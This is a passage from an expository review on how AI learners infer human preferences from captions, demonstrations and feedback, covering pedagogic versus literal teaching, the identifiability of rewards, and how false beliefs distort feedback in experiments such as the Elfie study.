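People might also leave these things out because they are hard to put into words, in which case different instructions would make little difference. To test this, Kamath and colleagues asked online workers to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. COCO's own instructions ask for none of the four kinds of information, and they tell annotators not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The instructions used for LLaVA-1.5's data and for PixMo, the captions collected for Molmo, both ask for counts and positions. The fourth set, written by the researchers, asks for all four kinds. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit.

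| Share of captions stating | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Researchers' own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Order in time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

Asking for counts and positions roughly doubled how often people gave them, but had no effect on how often they mentioned time. Only the researchers' instructions produced many statements about time or many negations. COCO's rule against describing the past or future may explain why its captions rarely mentioned time, but people mentioned it no more often under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions. With only 100 captions in each group, smaller differences, such as the drop in mentions of position from 21 to 14 per cent, may be due to chance.

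The experiment shows that people can easily supply this information when asked. But they volunteer little else, so whoever writes the instructions must already know what the learner lacks. The choice of pictures also matters. Most counts in these captions were of two objects, partly because few of the photographs showed more than two of anything.

Instructions work less well when the annotator is a model with the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data, following instructions that asked for counts and positions. Number words appear in 12.4 per cent of that data, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 6.0 per cent actually describes how many things are in the picture. Many of the false matches for number and position words were wrong descriptions, such as "left of" for something on the right.

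### Missing data or the wrong design?

CLIP's design, rather than its training captions, may explain the low scores. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a single vector, a list of numbers, and compares the vectors to match them. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that even perfect encoders could not arrange these vectors to respect attributes, positions and negation all at once. If so, better captions alone would not solve the problem. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes the trouble with negation to both its scarcity in captions and the use of a single vector, and notes that larger CLIP models have the same trouble. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that negation occurs in at most 0.7 per cent of training captions, but its solution is to add a component to CLIP that handles negation.

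One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the model's design and change its training data. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that further training on captions rich in negation raised CLIP's score on a multiple-choice test from 39.2 to 47.3 per cent. The lack of such captions was therefore part of the problem, but CLIP still got more than half the questions wrong.

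Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test on counting, using LLaVA-1.5. They trained two copies of the model on about 26,000 examples each. One copy's data was ordinary, with 6.9 per cent of examples involving counting. The other's had 39 per cent, the share people produced when given the team's own instructions. The original model scored 49.8 per cent, the copy with ordinary data 50.7 and the copy with more counting data 54.4.

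Training on the extra counting data improved accuracy by 3.7 points over training on ordinary data, or about 19 more correct answers out of 507. This suggests that the design doesn't rule out better counting, but the model remained far below human performance. The extra examples also came from existing counting questions, not from captions written under the new instructions. And because LLaVA-1.5 is generative, the result doesn't address the objection to CLIP's single vectors. Kamath and colleagues say that a full test would require a large new training set, which they could not afford.

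For contrastive models, the two causes probably reinforce each other. If a batch contains the caption "a dog left of a cat" and only one picture with both animals, the model can match them by the animals alone, without learning what "left of" means. As Kamath and colleagues point out, captioners tend to add such details only after the most noticeable contents, which are usually enough to identify the picture. More captions with "left of" would help such a model most if the batch also contained pictures with the dog to the right of the cat.

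### Too obvious or too much trouble?

An annotator may omit a detail because she thinks it is obvious or because mentioning it takes effort, and the two reasons call for different remedies. The teacher in the cup example had both reasons, as does a captioner who writes "a group of cats". Asking for the number should be enough if the captioner thinks it is of no interest, but if she is saving effort, she needs more time, better pay or an easier way to answer. The learner should also interpret the omission according to its cause, since leaving out the obvious suggests that things are as the teacher would expect, while an omission to save effort may only mean that the detail was tedious to record.

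An extra test by Kamath and colleagues gives a hint of which reason applies where. They took 50 of the photographs, kept COCO's instructions and required at least 50 words per caption. Brevity no longer saved any effort, and the share of captions stating a position or number roughly doubled, to 20 and 50 per cent. None contained a negation. This suggests that people had been leaving out positions and numbers partly to keep captions short, but that negations simply didn't occur to them as worth writing. (The captions did not mention time either, but COCO's instructions discouraged that.)

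Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)*, measured the effect of effort more directly. Eight experienced annotators described images, half by speaking and half by typing. Speakers gave an average of 46.65 details per image in 117 seconds, while typists gave 33.15 in 199 seconds. Both described the same pictures and presumably found the same things obvious, so the typists probably left out many details because typing them took too much effort. With only eight people, the size of the difference is uncertain, and some people may simply say more when speaking.

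People who check labels save effort too. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the rest also had to type in the correct ones. Those who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures and left more errors unmarked. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 for the others). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

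Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak, and the difficulty of spotting an error had a much larger effect in their study. People caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. An annotator who leaves an error uncorrected may therefore have missed it rather than avoided the work of fixing it.

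Fatigue appears to make labelling less reliable. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled texts by sentiment. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three people. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between the annotators fell fastest.

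It can be hard to detect when workers are saving effort, because what they write may still be true. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that most crowd workers maintained the same quality over time, but that about 7 per cent of those describing images gradually came to write sentences that would fit almost any picture. A check for factual errors would not catch these sentences, and a pragmatic learner would wrongly conclude from them that the picture contained nothing more specific to mention.

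## Is it safe to assume that a demonstration is a lesson?

A pragmatic learner assumes that its teacher chose what to show. Much training data comes from people who weren't trying to teach and were simply driving to work or finishing a task. A learner that treats such data as a lesson will infer meaning that nobody intended, while one that fails to recognize a real lesson loses the information in the teacher's choice of examples. Designers often can't tell which kind of data they have, so they have to decide which mistake to risk.

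### How people act when they are teaching

People behave differently when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked people to move around small grids on a screen, either to do a task or to show someone else how to do it.

In one experiment, 59 people went to one of three goals. Some were teaching a partner who didn't know which goal held the reward. Reaching the goal was enough to show which one it was, but the teachers also tended to choose a route that revealed it early. For example, the clearer route to the goal at the upper right was up and then right, because someone who went right first could have been heading for the goal at the lower right. On average, teachers took the clearer route in 1.82 of every three attempts, and the others took it in 1.05.

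The other experiment, with 58 people, involved coloured tiles. White tiles were safe, and a yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, which gives 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Players lost two points for stepping on a dangerous tile. The teachers knew that another person would watch them, then play on a different grid and add to the teachers' bonus.

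People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and stepped back and forth between safe colours. On average, teachers returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A detour across an orange tile shows the learner that orange is safe, which an efficient route that never touches orange would leave unclear.

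Ho and colleagues model this behaviour with a formula:

P(path | reward function) ∝ P(reward function | path)^α

The right side is the belief of an observer who thinks the person is just doing the task. The teacher favours paths that would lead this observer to infer the correct reward function, and α measures how strongly. This model fitted the teachers' paths better than a model of ordinary planning, even when the planning model allowed for quite random behaviour.

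Ho and colleagues then gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. The algorithm inferred reward functions closer to the true ones from the teachers' paths than from the others. A detour over orange tiles is good evidence for any learner that assumes people avoid danger, whether or not it also assumes that the person is teaching.

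However, the conditions were favourable. Everyone had first learned about the tiles by trial and error, so the teachers knew what a newcomer would not know. Detours over safe tiles also carried no penalty, and both groups won about the same number of points. The teacher in the cup example had neither advantage.

### Robots that expect to be taught

If people adapt their behaviour to a learner, a learner that knows this should infer more from that behaviour. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, propose building robots on this principle. They treat the person and the robot as players in a cooperative game with a shared reward that only the person knows. She is more likely to choose an action if she expects it to lead to more reward for the team, which depends partly on what the robot will infer from it. The robot assumes she chose this way when it interprets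 her action. Each player's behaviour depends on the other's, so the method looks for a pair of strategies that are consistent with each other.

In a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. At one point she waits. Adding spinach would have been a better move if she had wanted salad, so a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never infers this.

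Fisac and colleagues also simulated a kitchen with four recipes and people who varied in how reliably they chose the best action:

| Simulated person | Success when she ignores the robot's inferences and the robot is literal | Success when she teaches and the robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Very erratic (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Less erratic (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
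| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but the comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would learn from someone who isn't teaching. The simulated person also knows what the robot believes, whereas a real person has to guess.

Fisac and colleagues point out that even a willing teacher and a pragmatic robot can misunderstand each other. A person with a red button and a blue one could use each to ask for the object of the same colour, or each to ask for the object of the other colour. Either convention works perfectly if the person and the robot both use it. People usually settle on the obvious one, matching colours, though neither is mathematically better.

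### Which mistake is worse?

Milli and Dragan compare the two mistakes directly. Their grass example is simplest without any noise, so that nobody ever walks on forbidden grass. If grass is allowed, a literal walker still takes the pavement half the time, and a pedagogic one never does. Suppose the learner starts with equal odds and sees someone keep to the pavement:

Literal learner: P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

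Pragmatic learner: P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

If the walker was teaching, the literal learner is right but less certain than it could be. The pragmatic learner may be wrong if she was just walking, and seeing her walk on the pavement again won't correct the error.

One way to compare the pairings is by squared error. If the learner gives the truth a probability of p, its error is (1 − p)². Averaged over both possible rules and the walks each teacher might take, the errors are:

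| Teacher | Learner | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game in which teacher and learner share a payoff. If U is the payoff, with the teacher named first and the learner second, then:

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

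The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. With a pedagogic teacher, a pragmatic learner does at least as well as a literal one, because the proof defines it as the best possible response to her. This assumes that the learner knows exactly how she teaches.
2. A literal learner does at least as well with a pedagogic teacher as with a literal one, because she departs from ordinary behaviour only in ways that help it. She doesn't have to teach perfectly, but her efforts must not backfire.
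3. With a literal teacher, a literal learner does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best possible response to *her*. This assumes that people who aren't teaching behave exactly as the learner expects.

A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that the second pairing always performs worse, which is slightly too strong because the inequalities allow ties.

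Which learner is the best response also depends on the measure the payoff uses. Squared error rewards a learner for stating its real uncertainty, but the average probability given to the truth, which the Transmission Index measures, does not. By that second measure, a pragmatic learner would beat the literal learner above by 0.75 to 0.67, even with literal walkers, because the measure adds no extra penalty for being certain and wrong.

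Whether literal learners are better overall depends on how many people teach, so the theorem doesn't prove that they are. In the grass example, the pragmatic learner has the lower average squared error if more than 60 per cent of walkers are pedagogic. The theorem also doesn't cover a teacher who tries to inform the learner but misjudges its prior. The first step can then fail, as it does in the cup example.

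### A test on real people

People rarely behave exactly as a model predicts, so Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 participants. Each learner started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, updated them using a person's path and chose the most probable function. The pragmatic learner used a model of a teacher from later work by Ho's team, with the settings that had best matched people's demonstrations.

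As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were. But the literal learner also did better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In this experiment, a designer would have gained nothing from a pragmatic learner even if every participant had been teaching.

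With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, as expected. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some had not really been teaching. They found that the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of those who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach.

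They then simulated a group in which 70 per cent of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest the literal one. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90 per cent, while the literal learner's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person switched from step to step between teaching and simply doing the task. When everyone taught half the time, the pragmatic learner was still 97 per cent accurate. When the simulation instead used the balance between teaching and doing estimated for each real person, which varied a great deal, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent.

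This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic learner with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways the paper does not identify. The teachers may, for example, have pictured an observer who already expected some colours to be dangerous, rather than one with no expectations. The experiment was also small and used a single kind of task, so a pragmatic learner with a better account of teaching might do well on other tasks.

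### Why better prediction can mean worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner's guesses about the reward by giving the learner the human model in which people switch between teaching and doing. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either of the original ones, but the learner's guesses did not improve.

They use a small example to show how this can happen. There are two possible wishes, A and B, three possible behaviours and nine observations. Two models describe people with wish A identically and correctly, but differ about wish B:

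| | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with wish A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observed with wish B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate model's probabilities for wish B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Skewed model's probabilities for wish B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The accurate model matches the observed frequencies. It gives the nine behaviours a combined probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the skewed model's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

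Suppose a learner must infer the wishes from the behaviours, starting with equal odds. Under either model, behaviour 1 always means A and behaviour 3 always means B, so only the three cases of behaviour 2 matter. The accurate model gives A and B equal odds in these cases, so the combined probability of the three correct answers is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The skewed model gives B a probability of 2/3, and B is correct in two of the three cases, so the combined probability is (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, apparently a misprint, since that would reverse the result.) The skewed model is therefore better at inferring wishes, although it is worse at predicting behaviour.

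The skewed model does better here because its error happens to compensate for the learner's incorrect prior. The learner treats A and B as equally common, but B occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct prior, the accurate model would also score 0.148. Improving one part of a learner can make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

A human model can also become more accurate about details that are irrelevant to the person's wish. In the tile game, for instance, it could get better at predicting which of two white tiles people prefer, but that wouldn't help a learner work out whether orange is safe. Designers who want to know whether a human model helps a learner therefore need to test the learner's conclusions on some cases where they already know what the person wanted.

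### Where expecting a lesson has helped

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports gains from pairing pedagogic teachers with pragmatic learners. Both were simulated robots that arranged three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving blue to green also puts blue close to red, so the goal is unclear. A better demonstration moves green away from red and over to blue.

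To produce such demonstrations, the pedagogic teachers trained on an extra reward whenever they could recognise the goal from their own movements. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, they gave the same demonstration for two different goals 9 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for ordinary teachers. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the learners did as follows:

| Teacher | Learner | Goals inferred correctly | Goals reached |
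|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 30.9% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 49.6% | 62.7% |
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% |

The matched pair did best, though with 1,000 demonstrations per goal every pairing reached between 93 and 97 per cent of the goals. Pragmatic learners did much better than literal ones even with ordinary teachers, which seems to contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking.

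Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "pragmatic" in a different sense. Their pragmatic learner trains, as the pedagogic teachers did, to recognise goals from its own movements, which makes it better at recognising the goals of others. It doesn't assume that its teacher is pedagogic. The teacher also tells both kinds of learner whether each guess was right, so they find out when they are wrong, unlike the learner in the grass example. The results show that clear demonstrations and practice at inferring goals are valuable, but they provide little evidence about the risk of seeing a lesson where there is none.

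*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing that assumption on people. Its 36 participants compared pairs of imaginary mushrooms using scoring rules supplied by the researchers. One group of 12 only chose the better mushroom. Another 12 also compared the mushrooms feature by feature and described in words which features mattered. The learner treated any feature that a participant didn't mention as irrelevant. If someone preferred a mushroom for its colour and shape, the learner swapped the two mushrooms' weights and added the altered pair to its training data, with the same mushroom still preferred.

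The fuller answers produced more accurate reward models than the bare choices, especially when few features mattered. Some of the gain came from the feature-by-feature comparisons, but in simulations, assuming that unmentioned features were irrelevant also helped on its own. The assumption was reasonable here because the researchers had asked people what mattered, whereas a captioner who leaves out a banana's colour has not been asked. Peng and colleagues also limited the assumption, treating a feature as irrelevant only for the values in that pair.

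### The case against literal robots

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply to Milli and Dragan with an example in which a literal robot leaves some people unable to get what they want. A person and a robot build a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

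If she places hers at the side, a literal robot reasons, as it did about the pavement, that she would certainly do this for the squat shape and would do it half the time for the tall one. If the robot's prior for the squat shape is b, its belief rises to 2b/(1 + b), which is 2/3 for a prior of one half. But if the prior is below one third, its belief stays below one half, and the robot builds the tall shape whatever she does.

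A pragmatic robot expects someone who wants the tall shape to place a block on top, since that rules out the squat one. It therefore takes a block at the side as a request for the squat shape, whatever its prior. This avoids the problem in the cup example because either block is equally useful for the tall shape, so the person can signal clearly without hindering the task. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in games where every goal can be signaled clearly without reducing performance, one round of this reasoning is enough for the pair to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

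Milli and Dragan's ranking still holds in this game. Suppose that 10 per cent of people want the squat shape and the robot knows this. A literal robot always builds the tall shape and satisfies 90 per cent of people, whether or not they signal. A pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who signals as it expects, but only 55 per cent of people who don't, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. The pragmatic robot does better on average than the literal one only if more than about 78 per cent of people signal.

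Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the average isn't all that matters. The one person in ten who wants the squat shape has no move that will get it from a literal robot, but with a pragmatic robot everyone has a move that gets the shape they want, even if the robot's model of people is inaccurate. This is an advantage if people can discover which move to use, perhaps after seeing the robot build the wrong shape. But the study had no human participants, and people in the model have only a weak reason to signal. If the squat shape has a prior of 10 per cent and the imagined literal robot is fairly erratic (β = 1), someone who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.2 points by starting on top, in a game where success is worth two.

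### Working out who is teaching

A learner that deals with the same people repeatedly can make different assumptions about each of them. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three leading language models of 2025, GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, could adjust to two speakers who gave building instructions. Both speakers sometimes left out the colour or number of blocks. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a detail only when the model could infer it from the previous structure. When "Literal Lisa" left one out, inferring it that way gave the wrong answer in eight of 12 cases. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted.

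All three models filled Pia's gaps in the expected way 89 to 98 per cent of the time. They also reported less confidence about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, so they had detected the difference. In a second experiment, the models could give up five points to ask a question. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Asking gives a higher expected score whenever the usual inference has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right, so the best policy is to ask Lisa and never Pia.

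Bila and colleagues found that the models did not turn their doubts into this policy. The models either asked too many questions regardless of the speaker or guessed when they should have asked. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a learner can recognise an unreliable teacher and still act as if it had not.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them read more into what people do. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) develops one version of this idea. The robot estimates what its teacher thinks it believes and tells her whatever will correct her misconceptions most efficiently. The paper cites an earlier study with people in which statements of this kind led to more informative teaching. In the cup example, such a robot could have told the teacher that it expected to wash every cup, and she would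 have known to show it an unmarked one.

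## What if the teacher is wrong about the world?

A teacher who is mistaken about the facts can also mislead a learner. For example, a woman can walk to the station in 6 minutes by a path beside a ditch, or in 12 minutes by road. The path is firm, but she thinks it is slippery, so she takes the road. A learner that assumes she knows the path is firm concludes that she likes long walks, because she walks for twice as long as she needs to. If it later plans routes for her in another town, it will send her the long way round even where there is no ditch.

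### How a false belief passes for a wish

The exponential choice formula needs one more term to cover this case:

P(c | r, b) = exp(E_b[r(c)]) / Σ exp(E_b[r(c′)])

As before, c is the option she chose, r is her reward function and the temperature is 1. The new symbol b is her believed dynamics, meaning what she thinks each action leads to. E_b[r(c)] is the total reward she would expect from c if b were true, so her choice depends on both r and b. Most methods replace b with the true dynamics and adjust only r, so any effect of a false belief on her choices ends up in the inferred reward function.

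Suppose she loses 1 point for each minute of walking and 100 for a fall, and she thinks she has a one in three chance of falling on the path. She expects about −39 points from the path and −12 from the road, so she almost certainly takes the road. The learner knows that the path is firm and scores it at −6. It calculates that someone who wanted to save time would take the road with probability 1/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.25 per cent, while someone who gained a point from every minute of walking would take it 99.75 per cent of the time. Even if the learner began 99 per cent sure that she wanted to save time, it would be only 20 per cent sure after one trip by road and less than 0.1 per cent sure after two.

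The result changes if the learner allows a 10 per cent chance that she thinks the path is slippery. One trip by road then lowers the probability that she wants to save time only from 99 to 91 per cent, because a mistake about the path is the more likely explanation. The next few trips hardly change this figure. A woman in a hurry who thinks the path is slippery and a keen walker who doesn't will both keep taking the road, so the learner can't distinguish them by watching more trips.

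The learner can test whether the woman is in a hurry by watching her choose between two ordinary streets elsewhere, one short and one long. If she is in a hurry, she will take the short one. But this test works only if the learner is right that she acts sensibly, given what she believes.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour:

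p(R) = π

Here π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The planner p contains everything else that affects her behaviour, including her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The learner knows π perfectly and has to work out p and R.

The learner can't infer the teacher's reward function from her behaviour alone without knowing how she plans, because any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the behaviour the learner saw. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since her policy π already specifies what she does in every situation.

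Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward function. They show that several absurd accounts do well on this measure:

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
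| Ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever she in fact does | She wants exactly what she does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for whatever she in fact does | She hates everything she does |
| The true planner, reversed | The true reward function, reversed | She wants the opposite of what she really wants, and pursues it as badly as possible |

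The first three accounts need little more than a description of her behaviour, so they are among the simplest that fit. The fourth adds two minus signs that cancel out to the true account, so it is about as simple, but a machine that acted on it would work against her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true account is more complicated than the first three, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. A true account could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, although simplicity would still not distinguish it from its mirror image.

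Their poker example shows that opposite wishes can lead to the same action when combined with different beliefs. A player holds a full house and will lose only if her opponent, who has been playing very confidently, has four tens. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and think four tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

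### Assumptions that can separate beliefs from wishes

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that a learner must be given some, because it can't learn them from observation alone.

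One option is to assume that the learner knows what the teacher wants in some tasks. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018, *Where Do You Think You're Going?*) use those tasks to estimate her beliefs, then use the beliefs to infer what she wants in other tasks. They also assume that she acts almost optimally given her beliefs and that her beliefs stay the same. One known task is not enough, because the learner could explain anything she did by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. In some tests, Reddy and colleagues also kept the estimated beliefs close to reality by assuming that she expects only results that some available action could really produce.

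Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The beliefs the method inferred about the game's physics explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. A program could then help by working out where a player expected a key press to take the craft and moving the craft there.

Another approach uses differences between teachers' beliefs. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, in one mathematical setting, the behavior of two people with the same reward function but different beliefs about the dynamics can determine that function up to a constant. This requires both people to act optimally given their beliefs, and the learner to know those beliefs.

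A learner could instead try to infer from data how people turn wishes into actions. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a 2019 study that learned this model of people first and the reward function second ran into serious practical difficulties. People also change, and the woman who avoids the path may one day try it and find it firm. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people assume that a person's policy stays fixed, and instead studies people who are still learning.

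### Changing what people believe

Many researchers have assumed that false beliefs distort the feedback people give in multi-step tasks. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) tests this assumption in a randomised experiment with 211 people.

Participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a grid of 6 by 12 squares to reach a cookie without falling into any holes. Everyone had this same goal, and the researchers varied only what people believed about the ground. They showed everyone two landscapes, one of dry grass and one of ice and snow, then randomly assigned each person to one. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip under each of two plans and drew some routes.

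Shaheen and colleagues then randomly gave each person one of two instructions. The "safe" instruction described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe. The "danger" instruction described the ground as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. Neither specified a route, because the researchers wanted to measure the effect of beliefs rather than obedience.

After rating the risk again, participants gave three kinds of feedback in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

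- In comparisons, they chose the better of two routes.
- In corrections, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In interventions, they placed up to five obstacles that forced Elfie to plan again from that point.

The researchers scored each person's feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground, as opposed to stable ground.

They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here, the cause was the instruction, the effect was the feedback, and the intermediate variable was the belief that Elfie would slip. The analysis estimates how much the instruction changed the belief, and how much feedback varied with belief among people who had read the same instruction. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part that passes through belief. Any remaining difference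 in feedback between the two instruction groups is the direct effect.

| "Safe" instruction compared with "danger" | Grass | Ice and snow |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief that Elfie would slip | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback for each unit of belief | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, through belief | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
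| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The units are standard deviations, and negative numbers mean lower perceived risk or feedback better suited to stable ground. On grass, the "safe" instruction changed what people believed, which shifted their feedback by about 0.6 standard deviations. Neither interval includes zero, so neither indirect effect is likely to be due to chance. The indirect effect looks smaller on ice, but the difference from grass was not statistically significant.

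The kind of feedback made no significant difference either, so a designer who suspects that people misunderstand the task can't expect to solve the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections or a stop button. The effects may still differ somewhat, since a non-significant result doesn't prove that they are equal.

The direct effects show that belief, as the researchers measured it, accounts for only part of the change, a little over half on grass and about a third on ice. A single rating on a five-point scale may not capture everything someone believes about the ground, and some people may have treated the instruction as a hint about which route to draw. The link between belief and feedback is also less certain than the effect of the instruction, because the researchers assigned instructions at random but could not assign beliefs. More cautious people might both give higher risk ratings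 and prefer safer routes. The baseline answers help correct for this, but perhaps not fully.

The manipulation was also cruder than most real misunderstandings, which are usually subtler than the difference between completely safe and extremely slippery ground and may have smaller effects. About 97 per cent of participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, and 81 per cent were undergraduates. Participants never saw Elfie walk a route, so they could not discover a mistake by watching. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always help, because a cautious person may never let a machine try the route that would reveal her mistake.

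The study did not train a learner on the feedback, so it shows that beliefs affect the data but not what a learner would infer from that data. An earlier study tested this inference.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it avoids a living room with a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about this weakness gives the robot a low rating for missing a room. A learner that assumes she knows about it may infer that she doesn't want the robot to avoid places where it gets stuck.

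Their method, GeReL, infers the owner's reward function and her believed dynamics at the same time. It assumes that she imagines the best behaviour for the robot, given what she wants and believes, and rates the real behaviour by how well it matches:

expected rating = highest rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the robot she imagines would take action a in situation s, and n is the number of steps. Suppose the robot takes three steps that she would have given probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is about 0.43, so the method predicts a rating of about 2.2 on a scale up to 5. It then searches for the combination of wishes and beliefs that best explains all her ratings.

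Gong and Zhang first tested this on simulated people who rated a robot in a grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. Some of these people thought that the commands for up and down were swapped. Others had all four directions wrong. The table shows how far each method's rewards were from the true ones, so lower numbers are better:

| Method | Up and down swapped | All directions wrong |
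|---|---|---|
| GeReL, inferring rewards and beliefs | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| An older method adapted to infer both | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When up and down were swapped, both methods that assumed correct beliefs moved towards the opposite of the true rewards. A person who wants the robot to go up, but thinks that the "up" command moves it down, will approve when it uses the "down" command. A learner with a correct model of the commands infers from her approval of downward moves that the goal is at the bottom.

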